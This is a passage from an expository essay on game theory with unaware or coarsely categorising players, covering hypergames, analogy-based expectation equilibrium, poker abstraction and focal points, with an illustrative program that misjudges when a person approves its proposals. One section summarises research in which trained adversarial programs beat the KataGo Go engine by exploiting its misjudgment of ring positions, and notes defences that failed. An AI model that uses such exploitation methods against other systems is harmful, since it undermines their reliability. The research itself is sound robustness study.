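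Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, represent such changes by starting from a game tree, a diagram that branches wherever a player has a choice. They record at each decision point which courses of play the player moving there is aware of, and call the result an augmented game. The full model contains one augmented game for the actual situation and one for every game that some player might believe is the true one. It also specifies which of these games the player at each decision point believes they are playing.

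In a simple example, two players move in turn. The first can stop, which gives both players 1, or pass. If the first passes, the second can choose an action that gives the first player 0 and the second player 2, or another that is better for the first player. In one equilibrium, the first player passes and the second chooses the action that is better for the first. But a first player who is unaware of that action expects to get 0 by passing, and so stops. Nash equilibrium can't apply here because it would require this player to have a best reply to an action they can't describe.

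Halpern and Rêgo therefore define a generalized Nash equilibrium, which contains a strategy for every pair of a player and a game that this player might believe is the true one. Each strategy must be a best reply within that game. The Alice who sees all three of her actions and the Alice who sees only two count as separate decision makers, even if Bob only imagines the second. Halpern and Rêgo prove that such an equilibrium always exists by building an ordinary game whose players are these pairs.

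A player's doubts about what another player is aware of can be modeled as moves by chance. Suppose the first player knows about the better action but assigns probability p to the second player not knowing about it. If, for illustration, the good outcome is worth 2 to the first player, passing is worth 2(1 − p) on average, which is more than the 1 from stopping only if p is below one half.

The model can also represent a player who suspects that their picture of the game is missing something. The player adds a "virtual" move, which is an unnamed action by an opponent followed by a guess at the payoffs. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program that searches several moves ahead and then scores the position instead of playing the game out. A government that suspects its enemy has a weapon it can't describe could represent the weapon as a virtual move with terrible payoffs, and therefore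 open peace talks. The theory does not explain how to guess the payoffs, and the decision may depend almost entirely on that guess.

Discovery during play also weakens a traditional defence of some Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would want to carry out, such as blowing up the world if an opponent cheats. The defence is to imagine that each player gives a computer a fixed program at the start and can't intervene later. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that players who may later discover new moves can't write the whole program in advance. Once they return to rewrite it, the threat is no longer credible. Rêgo and Halpern therefore extend sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept that requires a best reply at every decision point, including those that the players don't expect to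 reach. They prove that every finite game with awareness has such an equilibrium.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper developed a different model in 2013, building on their lattice of state spaces. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2026) describes the model, which contains a forest of game trees, some with more branches than others. When a player reaches a point in one tree, the positions the player considers possible may all lie in a tree with fewer branches. Those positions represent both what the player knows and what the player can conceive of, so the modeller doesn't need to record awareness separately.

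Heifetz, Meier and Schipper predict behaviour using rationalizability instead of equilibrium. They keep every strategy that is a best reply to some belief consistent with the other players also being rational, and they assume that a surprised player looks for the explanation that credits the others with the most rationality. Unlike equilibrium, this doesn't require players to predict each other's choices correctly. It therefore seems better suited to players who see different games, because people usually learn to predict each other through experience, and someone who has just discovered an action has no experience of games that include it. However, rationalizability rules out less behaviour than equilibrium does.

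The forest also limits the mistakes players can make. As in the lattice, they never rule out the truth, so far as their vocabulary can describe it. Alice breaks this condition in the game with the secret action, because she can describe everything but is certain of something false. A modeller could include her by adding a chance move that decides whether Bob has heard of a3 and letting her assign probability zero to the true branch.

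Foo and Schipper have to rule out another kind of mistake to prove their theorem about two ways of randomising during a game. Players with perfect memories may still invent past events if they lack the concepts to explain how play reached its current point. The file-clearing assistant did something similar when it received a complaint about the tax records and concluded that the person had started using them again. Real players may well violate the condition that rules out this kind of mistake.

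### Hypergames

Researchers studying real conflicts had reached the central idea decades earlier. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) traces it to work Peter Bennett published between 1977 and 1980. A hypergame is a set of games, one for each player's perception of the conflict. Hypergames usually rank outcomes instead of giving them numerical payoffs, because it is hard to put a number on losing a war. Bennett and Malcolm Dando applied the idea to the fall of France in 1940, where one side failed to consider an option the other side had. The survey illustrates this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know about scissors. That player thinks paper can't lose, since it beats rock and ties with itself. Bennett called the result of such an oversight "strategic surprise".

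Later work arranged hypergames in levels. At level 0, all players see the same game. At level 1, they see different games but don't realise it, and at level 2, at least one of them realises that the others may see a different game. Level 3 adds beliefs about those beliefs. Higher levels can be defined without limit, but Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at level 3, partly because experiments suggest that people seldom reason further than that.

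The standard equilibrium for hypergames is much more restrictive than the concepts of Feinberg or of Halpern and Rêgo, because it requires the players' choices to form a Nash equilibrium in every perceived game. In the game with the secret action, a3 against b3 fails this test because it isn't an equilibrium of the full table and a3 doesn't appear in the table that Alice attributes to Bob. Only a2 against b1 passes. The standard equilibrium therefore selects cases in which play never reveals that the players see different games, which is odd because hypergame theory is meant to explain surprise.

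A variant called the hypergame normal form comes closer to what Alice needs. A player weights several hypotheses about the opponent and averages the behaviour they predict. Suppose Alice gives weight P to the hypothesis that Bob hasn't heard of a3 and will play b2, and the remaining weight to the hypothesis that he will play his equilibrium action b1. Then a3 is worth 4P + (1 − P), or 1 + 3P, on average, while a2 is worth 2 for certain, so she would still choose a3 whenever P was above one third. A slight suspicion that Bob knew about a3 wouldn't be enough to make her choose a2, because she would have to think the probability that he knew was more than two thirds.

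Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies that apply hypergames in ways suited to software agents, in areas such as cybersecurity and robotics. Many concern deception, where one agent exploits another's mistaken view of the game. Practical systems often simplify the theory or flatten its levels. The survey lists misaligned views between humans and agents among the opportunities researchers have barely explored.

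*Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) presents a program that takes the true game and an outcome that looks irrational, then searches for perceived games in which the players' choices make sense. The name is confusing because ordinary rationalizability starts from a game and identifies which strategies could be reasonable. The program uses answer-set programming, in which the user writes rules and a solver lists every solution that satisfies them. The user can require the outcome to be an equilibrium of every player's perceived game, or require only that each player's choice belong to some equilibrium of the game that player sees. Alice's choice of a3 fails even the weaker requirement if she sees the full table, because a3 is not part of any equilibrium of that game.

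One of Trencsenyi's cases is mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. If the players care about their combined payoff, cooperation is the best choice whatever the other does, since it gives 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 2 against a defector. Mutual cooperation would also make sense if neither player had thought of defecting. The search can find both explanations but can't determine which is true. The quality of its explanations also depends on the restrictions the user sets, because without any, it could justify every outcome as trivially an equilibrium of a game in which each player has only the action they took.

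### What an ordinary model loses

A modeller can turn these collections into ordinary games of incomplete information, but only by giving up some predictions. Each player in such a game has one of several types, where a type specifies what the player believes about the situation and about the other players' types. Feinberg translates a game with unawareness by turning every view into a type. Alice, whose type corresponds to her actual view, is certain that Bob has the type for G(AB). A Bob of that type is certain that Alice has the type for G(ABA), and so on. Any action missing from a view gets a payoff so bad that a player of the corresponding type would never choose it.

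The translation keeps every view but loses some of the connections between them. Feinberg's own solution, the extended Nash equilibrium, has two requirements. First, in the game they see, each player must play a best reply to what they expect the others to do. Second, two views that represent the same situation, including everything the players in it believe about each other, must come with the same predictions about behaviour. The equilibria of the translated game satisfy the first requirement but may not satisfy the second.

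The game with the secret action shows the difference. Bob understands Alice's view perfectly, so the second requirement implies that he predicts her action correctly. Only two outcomes are possible. Either Alice expects b2 and plays a3, while Bob expects a3 and plays b3, or Alice expects b1 and plays a2, while Bob expects a2 and plays b1.

In the translated game, Alice's actual view and Bob's picture of it are separate types, which can act differently. Alice might expect b2 and play a3, while Bob thinks she expects b1, so he predicts a2 and plays b1. She then gets 1 and he gets 0. Or she might play a2 while he expects a3 and plays b3, for payoffs of 2 and 1. Every type is playing a best reply, so both outcomes count as equilibria, and the model permits four combinations where the extended Nash equilibrium permitted two. Rationalizability allows the same four outcomes here.

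Halpern and Rêgo also convert their games into standard ones, but they lose nothing because each player in the standard game is a person paired with a perceived game. The Alice who sees the full table is then the same player wherever she appears, including in Bob's thoughts. Whether a translation loses predictions depends on whether it keeps track of which views are identical. Feinberg makes a similar point about his own translation, where restoring the lost predictions would mean reconstructing the original collection of games.

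It is less clear whether the extra predictions are worth having. Bob may understand Alice's view completely and still not know which of two equilibria she expects. Rêgo and Halpern also show that, essentially, a strategy is rationalizable in an ordinary game exactly when it belongs to a generalized Nash equilibrium of some suitable game with awareness built on that game. A modeller who is free to choose the players' views can therefore justify any rationalizable strategy as part of a generalized Nash equilibrium.

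### Beliefs that nobody holds

Players can also be wrong about each other's beliefs even when they share every concept. In *Capturing Misalignment*, Guarino and Ziegler (2025) study cases in which one person thinks another holds a belief that the other doesn't hold. They call this misalignment, but the term here doesn't refer to the goals of AI systems. In their example, Ann is certain that it will rain in Paris tomorrow, that Bob agrees, that he is certain she agrees, and so on without end. Bob is certain that it will stay dry, that Ann agrees, that she is certain he agrees, and so on.

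A model of this situation needs a type for Ann, who expects rain, and a type for Bob, who expects dry weather. But a standard type structure must also include every type that any of its types considers possible. Ann's type is certain that she faces a Bob who expects rain, so the structure must include that type of Bob. Likewise, Bob's type requires an Ann who expects dry weather. The structure then has four types, and nothing in it marks two of them as imaginary, so it looks the same as a model in which Bob might really have expected rain but happens not to.

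Guarino and Ziegler propose starting with a list of only the real types. They prove that misalignment is present exactly when this list isn't closed, meaning that some type on the list considers a type outside it possible. This is much easier to check than the direct definition, because it only requires looking at which types each real type considers possible, not comparing beliefs about beliefs at infinitely many levels.

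An incomplete list is hard to reason with, so each player then gets a separate type structure. Ann's smallest structure contains Ann and the Bob who expects rain, and Bob's smallest structure contains Bob and the Ann who expects dry weather. The analyst works out what follows within each structure and keeps only the results about real types. Standard models are the special case in which nobody imagines a type that doesn't exist and everyone uses the same structure. When both conditions fail, people can trade on their differing opinions even under adapted versions of the assumptions that normally rule out such trade.

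The Bob who has never heard of a3 and the assistant that sorts files by whether a person needs them are both imaginary types in this sense. Guarino and Ziegler concede that an analyst could predict the same behaviour with one large standard structure instead of separate ones, by discarding the imaginary types at the end, but they think the analyst then couldn't see why the behaviour arose.

Misalignment also depends on which types the analyst counts as real. If the analyst had thought Bob might well expect rain and had listed that type, Ann's belief would match a listed type, even though she would be just as wrong about Bob. Applying the definition therefore requires an observer who can find out what people actually believe. For the weather in Paris, asking Bob what he expects and Ann what she thinks he expects would be enough.

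## Players who group situations into coarse categories

A player can mispredict someone despite years of accurate evidence if that evidence averages over situations the other person treats differently. Suppose a program proposes changes to a company's software, and a person approves every routine change and refuses every change that touches the payroll. Routine changes come up three times as often as payroll changes. Both sides can tell the two kinds apart, so this isn't a case of unawareness. But the program keeps a single approval rate of 75% for all its proposals.

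The program gets 1 for an approved proposal, −2 for a refused one, and 0 for making no proposal. It therefore expects 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 from any proposal, so it proposes every change that comes up. But each payroll proposal is refused and earns it −2. More experience won't correct the mistake, because about 75 of the next hundred proposals will again be approved.

The person tracks payroll changes separately from routine ones, and sees approval rates of 0% and 100%. A program that had learned from that record would have stopped proposing payroll changes after a few refusals, so the person concludes that this one is defying the rule, or perhaps testing whether anyone is paying attention. Suppose the person then becomes stricter in general and also refuses one in five routine changes. The overall approval rate drops to 60%, a proposal is now worth −0.2, and the program stops proposing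 anything, including useful changes. To the person, this looks like proof that the program responds only to pressure.

### Correct on average

Jehiel, in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, sets out a solution concept for players like this program, which he first published in 2005. Each player sorts the situations in which others must act into analogy classes. All the situations in a class must offer the same actions, such as approving and refusing. The player has one expectation per class, and chooses a best reply as if the others behaved that way in every situation in the class. In equilibrium the expectation has to match the true average:

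β(α) = Σ P(s) σ(s) / Σ P(s)

Both sums run over the situations s in the class α. P(s) is how often play reaches s, and σ(s) is the probability that the other player takes a given action there. For approvals in the payroll example, the formula gives (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 + 1) = 75%.

If every class contains only one situation, the players' expectations are correct everywhere and analogy-based equilibrium reduces to a standard refinement of Nash equilibrium. Every finite game has at least one analogy-based equilibrium, however the players group situations.

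Jehiel imagines a series of new players who each play once, after seeing summary statistics about their predecessors. They need to know the rules, their own payoffs and these statistics, but not how the other players think or what they want. Many theories of the person's behaviour would fit a 75% approval rate, including the true one. Jehiel assumes that players adopt the simplest theory, that the rate is 75% in every situation.

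The weights P(s) depend on the players' own choices, which can keep behaviour from settling down. Suppose preparing a payroll change lowers the program's payoff by an extra 0.4. If the program proposes all of them, it expects 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15 from each, so it should stop. Once it stops, its record contains only routine changes and its approval rate climbs to 100%. A payroll proposal then seems to be worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the program should start again. Behaviour is steady only if the program proposes a random three quarters of the payroll changes. Its approval rate is then 3/3.75 = 80%, which makes a payroll proposal worth 0.

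This version is even easier to misread. The program proposes every routine change but only some payroll changes, so it evidently distinguishes between the two, and the person may conclude that the payroll proposals it does make are deliberate. But the program uses the distinction only to calculate its own payoffs, not to predict what the person will do.

For the same reason, an ordinary lack of information can't explain the behaviour, because a program that couldn't tell the two kinds of change apart would have to treat them alike. Jehiel makes the point more generally with a pair of two-action games. The players know which game they are in, but have one expectation for both. He shows that no choice of new payoffs and information for the two games would make their Nash equilibria match the full set of analogy-based equilibria. (There is a way round this for games without successive moves,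 if a player's payoff in one game may depend on what others do in the other game.)

### Cooperation and laboratory evidence

Coarse expectations can also help players. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing either to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Standard theory predicts that the first player will end the game at once, by the same backward reasoning that rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. Feinberg's players cooperated for nine rounds because each thought the other had never heard of defection. Jehiel's players know all the moves, but each groups all of the other's decisions together and expects the same pass rate at every turn. If the game usually lasts until near the end, that rate is high, so passing looks safe until very late.

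Jehiel finds that in a steady state without randomising, play stops either near the start or near the end. It can't stop in the middle, because the player who didn't take would have a record of only passes. The other player would then expect more passes and would rather wait. Experiments find much more passing than standard theory predicts, though this alone could have other explanations.

Huck, Jehiel and Rutter ran a more direct test in 2011. Their subjects played two games equally often and received statistics about how people in the other role had behaved. Some subjects got separate figures for each game, and others got figures pooled across both. Subjects with pooled figures behaved close to what analogy-based equilibrium predicts. Another group received only the raw records, and when these were hard to process, some subjects behaved as if they had pooled the games themselves. The experiment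 doesn't show which categories people would form if there were many ways to pool the data. Jehiel calls the experimental testing of the theory "still in its infancy".

### Where categories come from

The payroll program might keep a single approval rate because its developers logged only one. It might also have had the full log but detected only some of its features, or have simplified the log to make learning easier. Jehiel allows for all three explanations, but most of the theory takes the categories as given. That leaves the modeller free to choose among groupings that can produce very different predictions.

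Jehiel and Mohlin (2025), in *Categorization in Games*, derive the categories from the bias-variance trade-off. A category that is too narrow contains too few observations for a reliable average, but widening it too far mixes in unlike situations, and the average is then wrong for many of them. In the model, each generation of players learns from the behaviour of the last. Players give a situation its own category if it accounts for more than a threshold share of the observations. They group rarer situations with others they consider similar, unless they consider them completely unlike. The judgements of similarity come from outside the model, so the modeller still has some freedom.

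Under this rule, the payroll program would alternate between being right and being wrong. A quarter of its proposals concern payroll, which is enough for a separate category, so the next generation of the program learns that the person never approves payroll changes and stops proposing them. The generation after that inherits almost no payroll observations, so it groups payroll with routine changes, finds an approval rate near 100%, and proposes everything. The person would see the program comply in one generation and apparently defy them in the next, though neither the rule nor the program's aims had changed. A program that treated payroll as completely unlike routine work would avoid the cycle.

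Jehiel and Mohlin find a similar cycle in a market where only the seller knows a good's quality. Buyers learn about quality only when a sale goes through, and they group similar qualities together. Their offers rise and fall without settling, and never drop below the Nash equilibrium price. In both cases, a player's actions determine which evidence the next generation gets, and that evidence determines the categories.

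### Groupings that never settle

In *Endogenous Clustering and Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium*, Jehiel and Weber (2025) model a player whose memory limits them to a fixed number of categories. The player puts each game in the category whose average opponent behaviour is closest to the opponent's behaviour in that game. K-means clustering, a machine-learning method, sorts data points in the same way. Unlike the data points, however, the opponent's behaviour may change in response to how the player has grouped the games.

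Their example uses three versions of matching pennies, which arise equally often. Row chooses up or down and Column chooses left or right. Row's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1 + x, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If x is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in the three games, Column plays left 40%, 33% and 29% of the time in Nash equilibrium. These probabilities, given by 1/(2 + x), leave Row indifferent between up and down. Column can distinguish all three games, but Row has only two categories and must group two of the games together.

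Suppose Row lumps the games with x = 0.5 and x = 1. Row then expects the same chance of left in both, so it can't be indifferent in both. It turns out that Row must be indifferent when x = 0.5 and always play up when x = 1. Column anticipates this and never plays left when x = 1. The average over the two games still has to be 40% to keep Row indifferent in the first, so Column plays left 80% of the time there. Lumping the games together has driven Column's behaviour in them apart. The same calculation works for the other groupings:

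| Games that Row lumps | Column plays left in these | Their average | Column plays left in the third game | What Row should regroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 80% and 0% | 40% | 29% | Game 1, since 0% is closer to 29% |
| 1 and 1.5 | 67% and 0% | 33% | 40% | Game 1, since 67% is closer to 40% |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 80% and 0% | 40% | 33% | Game 1.5, since 0% is closer to 33% |

No grouping is stable, because whichever game Row groups the middle game with, Column's response makes the middle game look more like the other one. Row therefore keeps moving it back and forth.

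Jehiel and Weber prove that a steady state always exists in finite settings if people in the same role can use different groupings. In such a population, people with the same data and memory could sort the games differently and still predict the opponent equally well. A disagreement about categories therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one side has worse evidence.

Other settings have the opposite problem, because several different groupings can each reinforce themselves. When players want to match one another's actions, lumping two games together makes behaviour in them more alike, which justifies the lumping. Two societies could then settle on different categories and each see evidence that its own are right. Jehiel and Weber find that groupings reinforce themselves when a higher action by one player makes the other want to go higher too, as with prices set by competing firms. Groupings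 tend to undermine themselves when a higher action makes the other player want to go lower, as with quantities of output.

*Machine-Learning to Trust* (2025) also lets the number of categories vary, so that players weigh the gain in accuracy from an extra category against a penalty for adding it. The players interact over time, so their strategies determine how often each situation comes up.

Players who use coarse categories don't necessarily lose out in the long run to players with correct models. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) finds that people who reason by analogy classes can invade a society of people with correct models, and that the two groups can coexist. A possible reason, which Jehiel suggests in another context, is that a coarse grouping can commit a player to behaviour that others have to adapt to. Such behaviour would be less credible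 from a player with correct expectations, because the others would know that this player was tempted to deviate.

### How a sharper player exploits coarse ones

Someone who knows which averages another player relies on can manipulate what that player infers from them. Jehiel's example is a worker on probation. With illustrative numbers, an employer watches a new worker for 10 days and then decides whether to monitor or trust them for the next 90. Monitored workers work every day, but monitoring costs 30% of the value of their work. Trusted workers slack off every day because they prefer slacking to the bonus for effort. An employer who understood this would always monitor.

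Half the workers are patient and plan ahead, while the other half care only about today. The employer can't see which is which, and knows only how often each type has worked in the past, averaged over all 100 days. The equilibrium looks like this:

1. Impatient workers slack through probation. The employer monitors them, and they work for the remaining 90 days. Their average is 90%.
2. Patient workers work for the last 5 days of probation. The employer trusts them, and they slack for the remaining 90 days. Their average is 5%.
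3. A new worker works on 5 of the 10 days. This would be extremely unlikely for someone with a 5% chance of working each day, and less so for someone with a 90% chance. By Bayes' rule, the employer becomes 96% sure that the worker is the impatient type.
4. The employer therefore expects work on 87% of the remaining days. This beats the 70% that would be left after paying for monitoring, so the employer trusts the worker, who does nothing for 90 days.

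Four days of work wouldn't have been enough. The employer mistakenly treats the averages as facts about two kinds of people, when they mostly result from the employer's own decision to monitor or trust. The patient worker passes for an impatient one by working during probation, which no impatient worker does. In standard reputation models, a player can't on average make observers more confident of a false identity, but here that happens routinely.

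Jehiel also considers what happens if some employers do understand and always monitor. Their patient workers work hard after probation, which raises the average for patient workers, so patient workers have to work hard for longer during probation to fool the coarse employers, who benefit. But if nearly all employers monitor, every type of worker has an average close to 100%, and the few coarse employers trust everybody.

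Ettinger and Jehiel developed this theory of deception in 2010. They based it on the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's actions by their character and neglect their circumstances. In their example, the seller of a house admits to small faults in the heating. The buyer concludes that the seller is honest, and so believes a lie that is worth more to the seller, that another buyer is waiting.

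In 2021 Ettinger and Jehiel reported an experiment in which an adviser repeatedly tells another player about a state of the world that only the adviser can see, and one round matters much more than the rest. The deceptive tactic is to tell the truth until that round and then lie. Standard theory predicts that advisers will use this tactic only some of the time and that it will earn them no more than their other tactics. Advisers used it much more often than predicted, and it earned them more on average. Not all advisers used it and not all of the other players fell for it, which Ettinger and Jehiel explain by assuming that only some subjects grouped situations into coarse categories.

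A more sophisticated player may be able to choose the categories that others use. An auction house that publishes past bids can report them separately for each auction format or pool them, and bidders who rely on those statistics will group the formats the same way. Jehiel showed in 2011 that a suitable choice of formats and statistics always raises more revenue than the best possible auction with fully rational bidders.

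### Equilibrium when every model is wrong

Coarse categories are one reason a player's model may be unable to fit the facts. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo's Berk–Nash equilibrium covers players with such models more generally. A player starts with a set of models, none of which need be true. Through experience, the player keeps only the models closest to the actual distribution of what the player observes. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of true to predicted probabilities. The player then chooses a best reply to the remaining models.

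Suppose the payroll program can consider only models in which the person is equally likely to approve any proposal. The model closest to the person's actual behaviour has an approval rate of 75%, so the program behaves exactly as before. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that the two concepts always coincide when, in the player's models, behaviour is uniform within each analogy class.

The two causes of the mistake require different corrections. If the program lumps payroll and routine changes together because its log doesn't separate them, a log that does is enough. If all its models rule out a difference between them, it could see every refusal labeled as payroll and still settle on 75%. Someone who saw only the program's proposals couldn't tell which cause applied, but could find out by giving it separate figures and checking whether its proposals changed.

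Self-confirming equilibrium, an older concept, allows any belief that fits what a player observes. A program that sees only the pooled 75% could believe the truth, or that the person approves every payroll change and two thirds of routine ones, or anything in between. Because the true belief always fits, every Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming equilibrium. Jehiel's concept makes sharper predictions because it allows only the simplest belief. Jehiel also criticizes Berk–Nash equilibrium for taking the player's set of models as given without explaining where they come from. The same criticism applies to analogy classes unless something outside the theory, such as the format of a log, determines them.

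Players in all these theories trust their models too much. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) instead studies players who suspect that all their models are wrong. In one version of the theory, a player takes an action's expected payoff under each possible behaviour of the others, adds a penalty for behaviours far from the player's models, and values the action at the lowest total. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a smaller λ makes the player more cautious.

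In the payroll example, a program with a single model of 75% approval would value a proposal at

−λ ln(0.75e^(−1/λ) + 0.25e^(2/λ))

With a very large λ this is close to the original 0.25. It falls to 0 when λ is about 3.8 and to −0.25 when λ is 2. A sufficiently cautious program therefore stops making payroll proposals, which limits the damage from its bad categories. But it also stops making routine proposals, because it has the same expectation for both, so it does no useful work. It then gets no more feedback that could contradict its model.

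Formenti finds that caution can also stop a Nash equilibrium from being a self-confirming equilibrium. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, players randomise between actions that have the same expected payoff. If one of those actions is more sensitive to errors in the model, a cautious player will no longer be indifferent and may refuse to randomise. More informative feedback still narrows the set of equilibria. More caution does not always widen it, as Formenti shows with a counterexample, even though caution makes players less willing to try actions that would expose their errors.

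### Poker programs and bet sizes

Designers of poker programs chose coarse categories deliberately. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to solve directly. Starting in the 2000s, researchers built a smaller game that merged similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, computed an approximate equilibrium for it, and used that strategy to play the full game. A human opponent could still bet any amount, so the program had to treat each bet as one of the sizes in the smaller game.

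A poker program that rounds each bet to the nearest size in its model is easy to exploit. In simple models of betting, a player who faces a bet of x times the pot should call with probability 1/(1 + x), so that a bluff breaks even. This means calling two thirds of the time against a half-pot bet and half the time against a pot-sized one. Suppose a program has strategies for only those two sizes and a human bluffs with 0.76 of the pot. The program rounds up to a full pot and calls half the time. The human wins the pot half the time and loses 0.76 pots the other half, for an average profit of 0.12 pots per bluff. With a strong hand, the human can bet 0.74 of the pot instead, which the program rounds down to half the pot and therefore calls too often.

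Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a randomised rule in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* (2013). If a bet x lies between known sizes A and B, all measured in pots, the program reads it as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and otherwise as B. They called this the pseudo-harmonic mapping. For a bet of 0.75 with known sizes of 0.5 and 1, it gives (0.25 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.75) = 3/7. The program therefore calls with probability 3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 4/7, which is exactly 1/(1 + 0.75). In this simple model, the bluff no longer makes money. But the program still plays on as if the bet had been a different size, so it has the wrong pot in mind for the rest of the hand.

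Dividing situations into finer categories can make a player easier to beat. In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (2009), Kevin Waugh and colleagues used a poker game small enough to measure exactly how much a perfect opponent could win. Some programs with finer categories lost more to that opponent than programs with coarser ones. The equilibrium of a simplified game protects a player only against opponents who are confined to the same simplification, and with finer categories a program can learn to exploit weaknesses that real opponents don't have. Waugh and colleagues also proved that finer categories can't hurt in this way if the program prepares against an unrestricted opponent, though that takes far more computation.

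Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Sandholm, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017. When an opponent made a bet later in a hand that wasn't in its simplified game, Libratus added the exact bet and solved the rest of the hand again instead of translating the bet. Early in a hand, where this would have taken too long, it rounded the bet to one of a set of closely spaced sizes. Each night it computed responses to some of the missing sizes that the professionals had used most, which could close gaps they had found that day. DeepStack, another program from the same period, also responded to the actual bet by solving again at each decision. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, still used the pseudo-harmonic mapping to translate bets in the first betting round that were close to a size in its simplified game.

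### Positions that Go programs misjudged

Go programs use a neural network, not a hand-written list of categories, to estimate who is winning. A search through possible moves builds on these estimates. KataGo, a leading open-source program, was far stronger than any human by the early 2020s. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker was poor at ordinary Go and lost to human amateurs.

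The adversarial program's main method was to lead KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. People could learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games in 2023 against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play. The games show that the network badly misjudged a class of positions that ordinary play seldom reaches, so it had little evidence to correct its judgements there. Grouping rings with safe groups would fit this behaviour, but the games alone can't establish that the network had any such category.

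In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training a new attacker against each. The attackers won 91% of games against a version of KataGo that had trained on examples of the ring positions, 81% against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against a program with a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the original attack, but most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. Training on known examples had corrected the network's judgement of those examples, but not of the whole class of ring positions.

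## Coordination when players notice different features

Opponents in poker or Go can gain from each other's blind spots. Players who want the same outcome have no reason to exploit each other, but they can still fail to coordinate because they describe their options differently. Suppose two people each pick one of three objects and win a prize only if they pick the same one. A standard payoff table for this game has three rows and three columns, and nothing in it distinguishes the objects. Each player can guarantee at most a one-in-three chance of matching, by picking at random.

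People often do much better because they use features that the table leaves out. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to these features in 1960, and an option that stands out to all the players is now called a focal point. For example, when two people win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, most say heads. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) point out that theories that ignore names can't distinguish this game from one in which the players win by naming different sides, because swapping the names on one player's coin turns either game into the other. But the second game is much harder in practice, because nothing about a coin suggests which player should say heads.

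### The odd one out

A focal point helps only if both players notice what makes it stand out. Charness and Sontuoso (2023), in *The Doors of Perception*, give the example of a cyan triangle, a cyan diamond and a lavender triangle. Someone who thinks about colour picks the only lavender object, and someone who thinks about shape picks the only diamond. Both choices are sensible, but these two people will never match. If the objects are in a column with the cyan triangle at the top, someone who thinks about position may pick that one, so any of the three can be the obvious choice, depending on which feature a player notices.

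Michael Bacharach analysed such cases in the 1990s in what became known as variable frame theory. A frame is the set of features a player uses to describe the options, and players can choose only among options as they describe them. A player who thinks only about shape can choose "the diamond" or "a triangle", which means picking one of the two triangles at random. If both players think only about shape, they always match when both choose "the diamond" but only half the time when both choose "a triangle", so the diamond is the better choice as well as the more noticeable one.

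Bacharach also held that players can respond only to types of partner whose features they notice themselves. Someone who chooses among marbles without thinking about size can't wonder whether their partner is choosing by size. (Feinberg's games have a similar rule for actions.) In Bacharach's theory, each feature comes to mind for a fixed share of people, and players who notice the feature know that share. This seems reasonable for people with long experience of each other, but less so for strangers looking at unfamiliar objects.

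### Frame-dependent rationalizability

Charness and Sontuoso drop the assumption that players know what share of players notice each feature. Their model uses a lattice of state spaces, with one space for each combination of features. Someone who notices colour and shape can therefore imagine partners who notice both, only one, or neither, but can't imagine a partner who notices position.

Frame-dependent rationalizability is the ordinary kind with two added restrictions on what a player may believe about each type of partner:

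- If several objects have the same description for a partner, the partner is equally likely to pick any of them.
- If one object has its own description and the others share one, the partner is more likely to pick the odd one out than any of the others.

Suppose a player who notices only colour thinks there is a 40% chance that the partner also notices colour and a 60% chance that the partner notices nothing.

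1. A partner who notices nothing picks each object with probability one third. A partner who notices colour is more likely to pick the lavender triangle than either cyan object. Whatever the exact numbers, the player's best reply is the lavender triangle.
2. A partner who notices colour can reason the same way, so the player should expect that partner to pick the lavender triangle for certain.
3. The lavender triangle then gives a 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 60% chance of matching, and each cyan object gives 20%.

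The player would choose the lavender triangle even if the partner were very unlikely to notice colour, because a partner who notices nothing gives the player no reason to prefer one object over another.

If the player now notices shape too, some of the partners who seemed to notice nothing may be thinking about shape. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the partner notices only colour, a 50% chance that they notice only shape, and a 10% chance that they notice neither. The diamond now gives a 53% chance of matching and the lavender triangle 43%, so the player switches to the diamond. The player switches because they can now imagine a partner who notices only shape, not because they have learned anything about this particular partner.

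Partners who notice both features are harder to predict. They can describe each object uniquely, so neither restriction determines which one they will pick. If such partners are common and favour the lavender triangle, it could be the better choice even when the most common type of partner notices only shape.

### An experiment in noticing more

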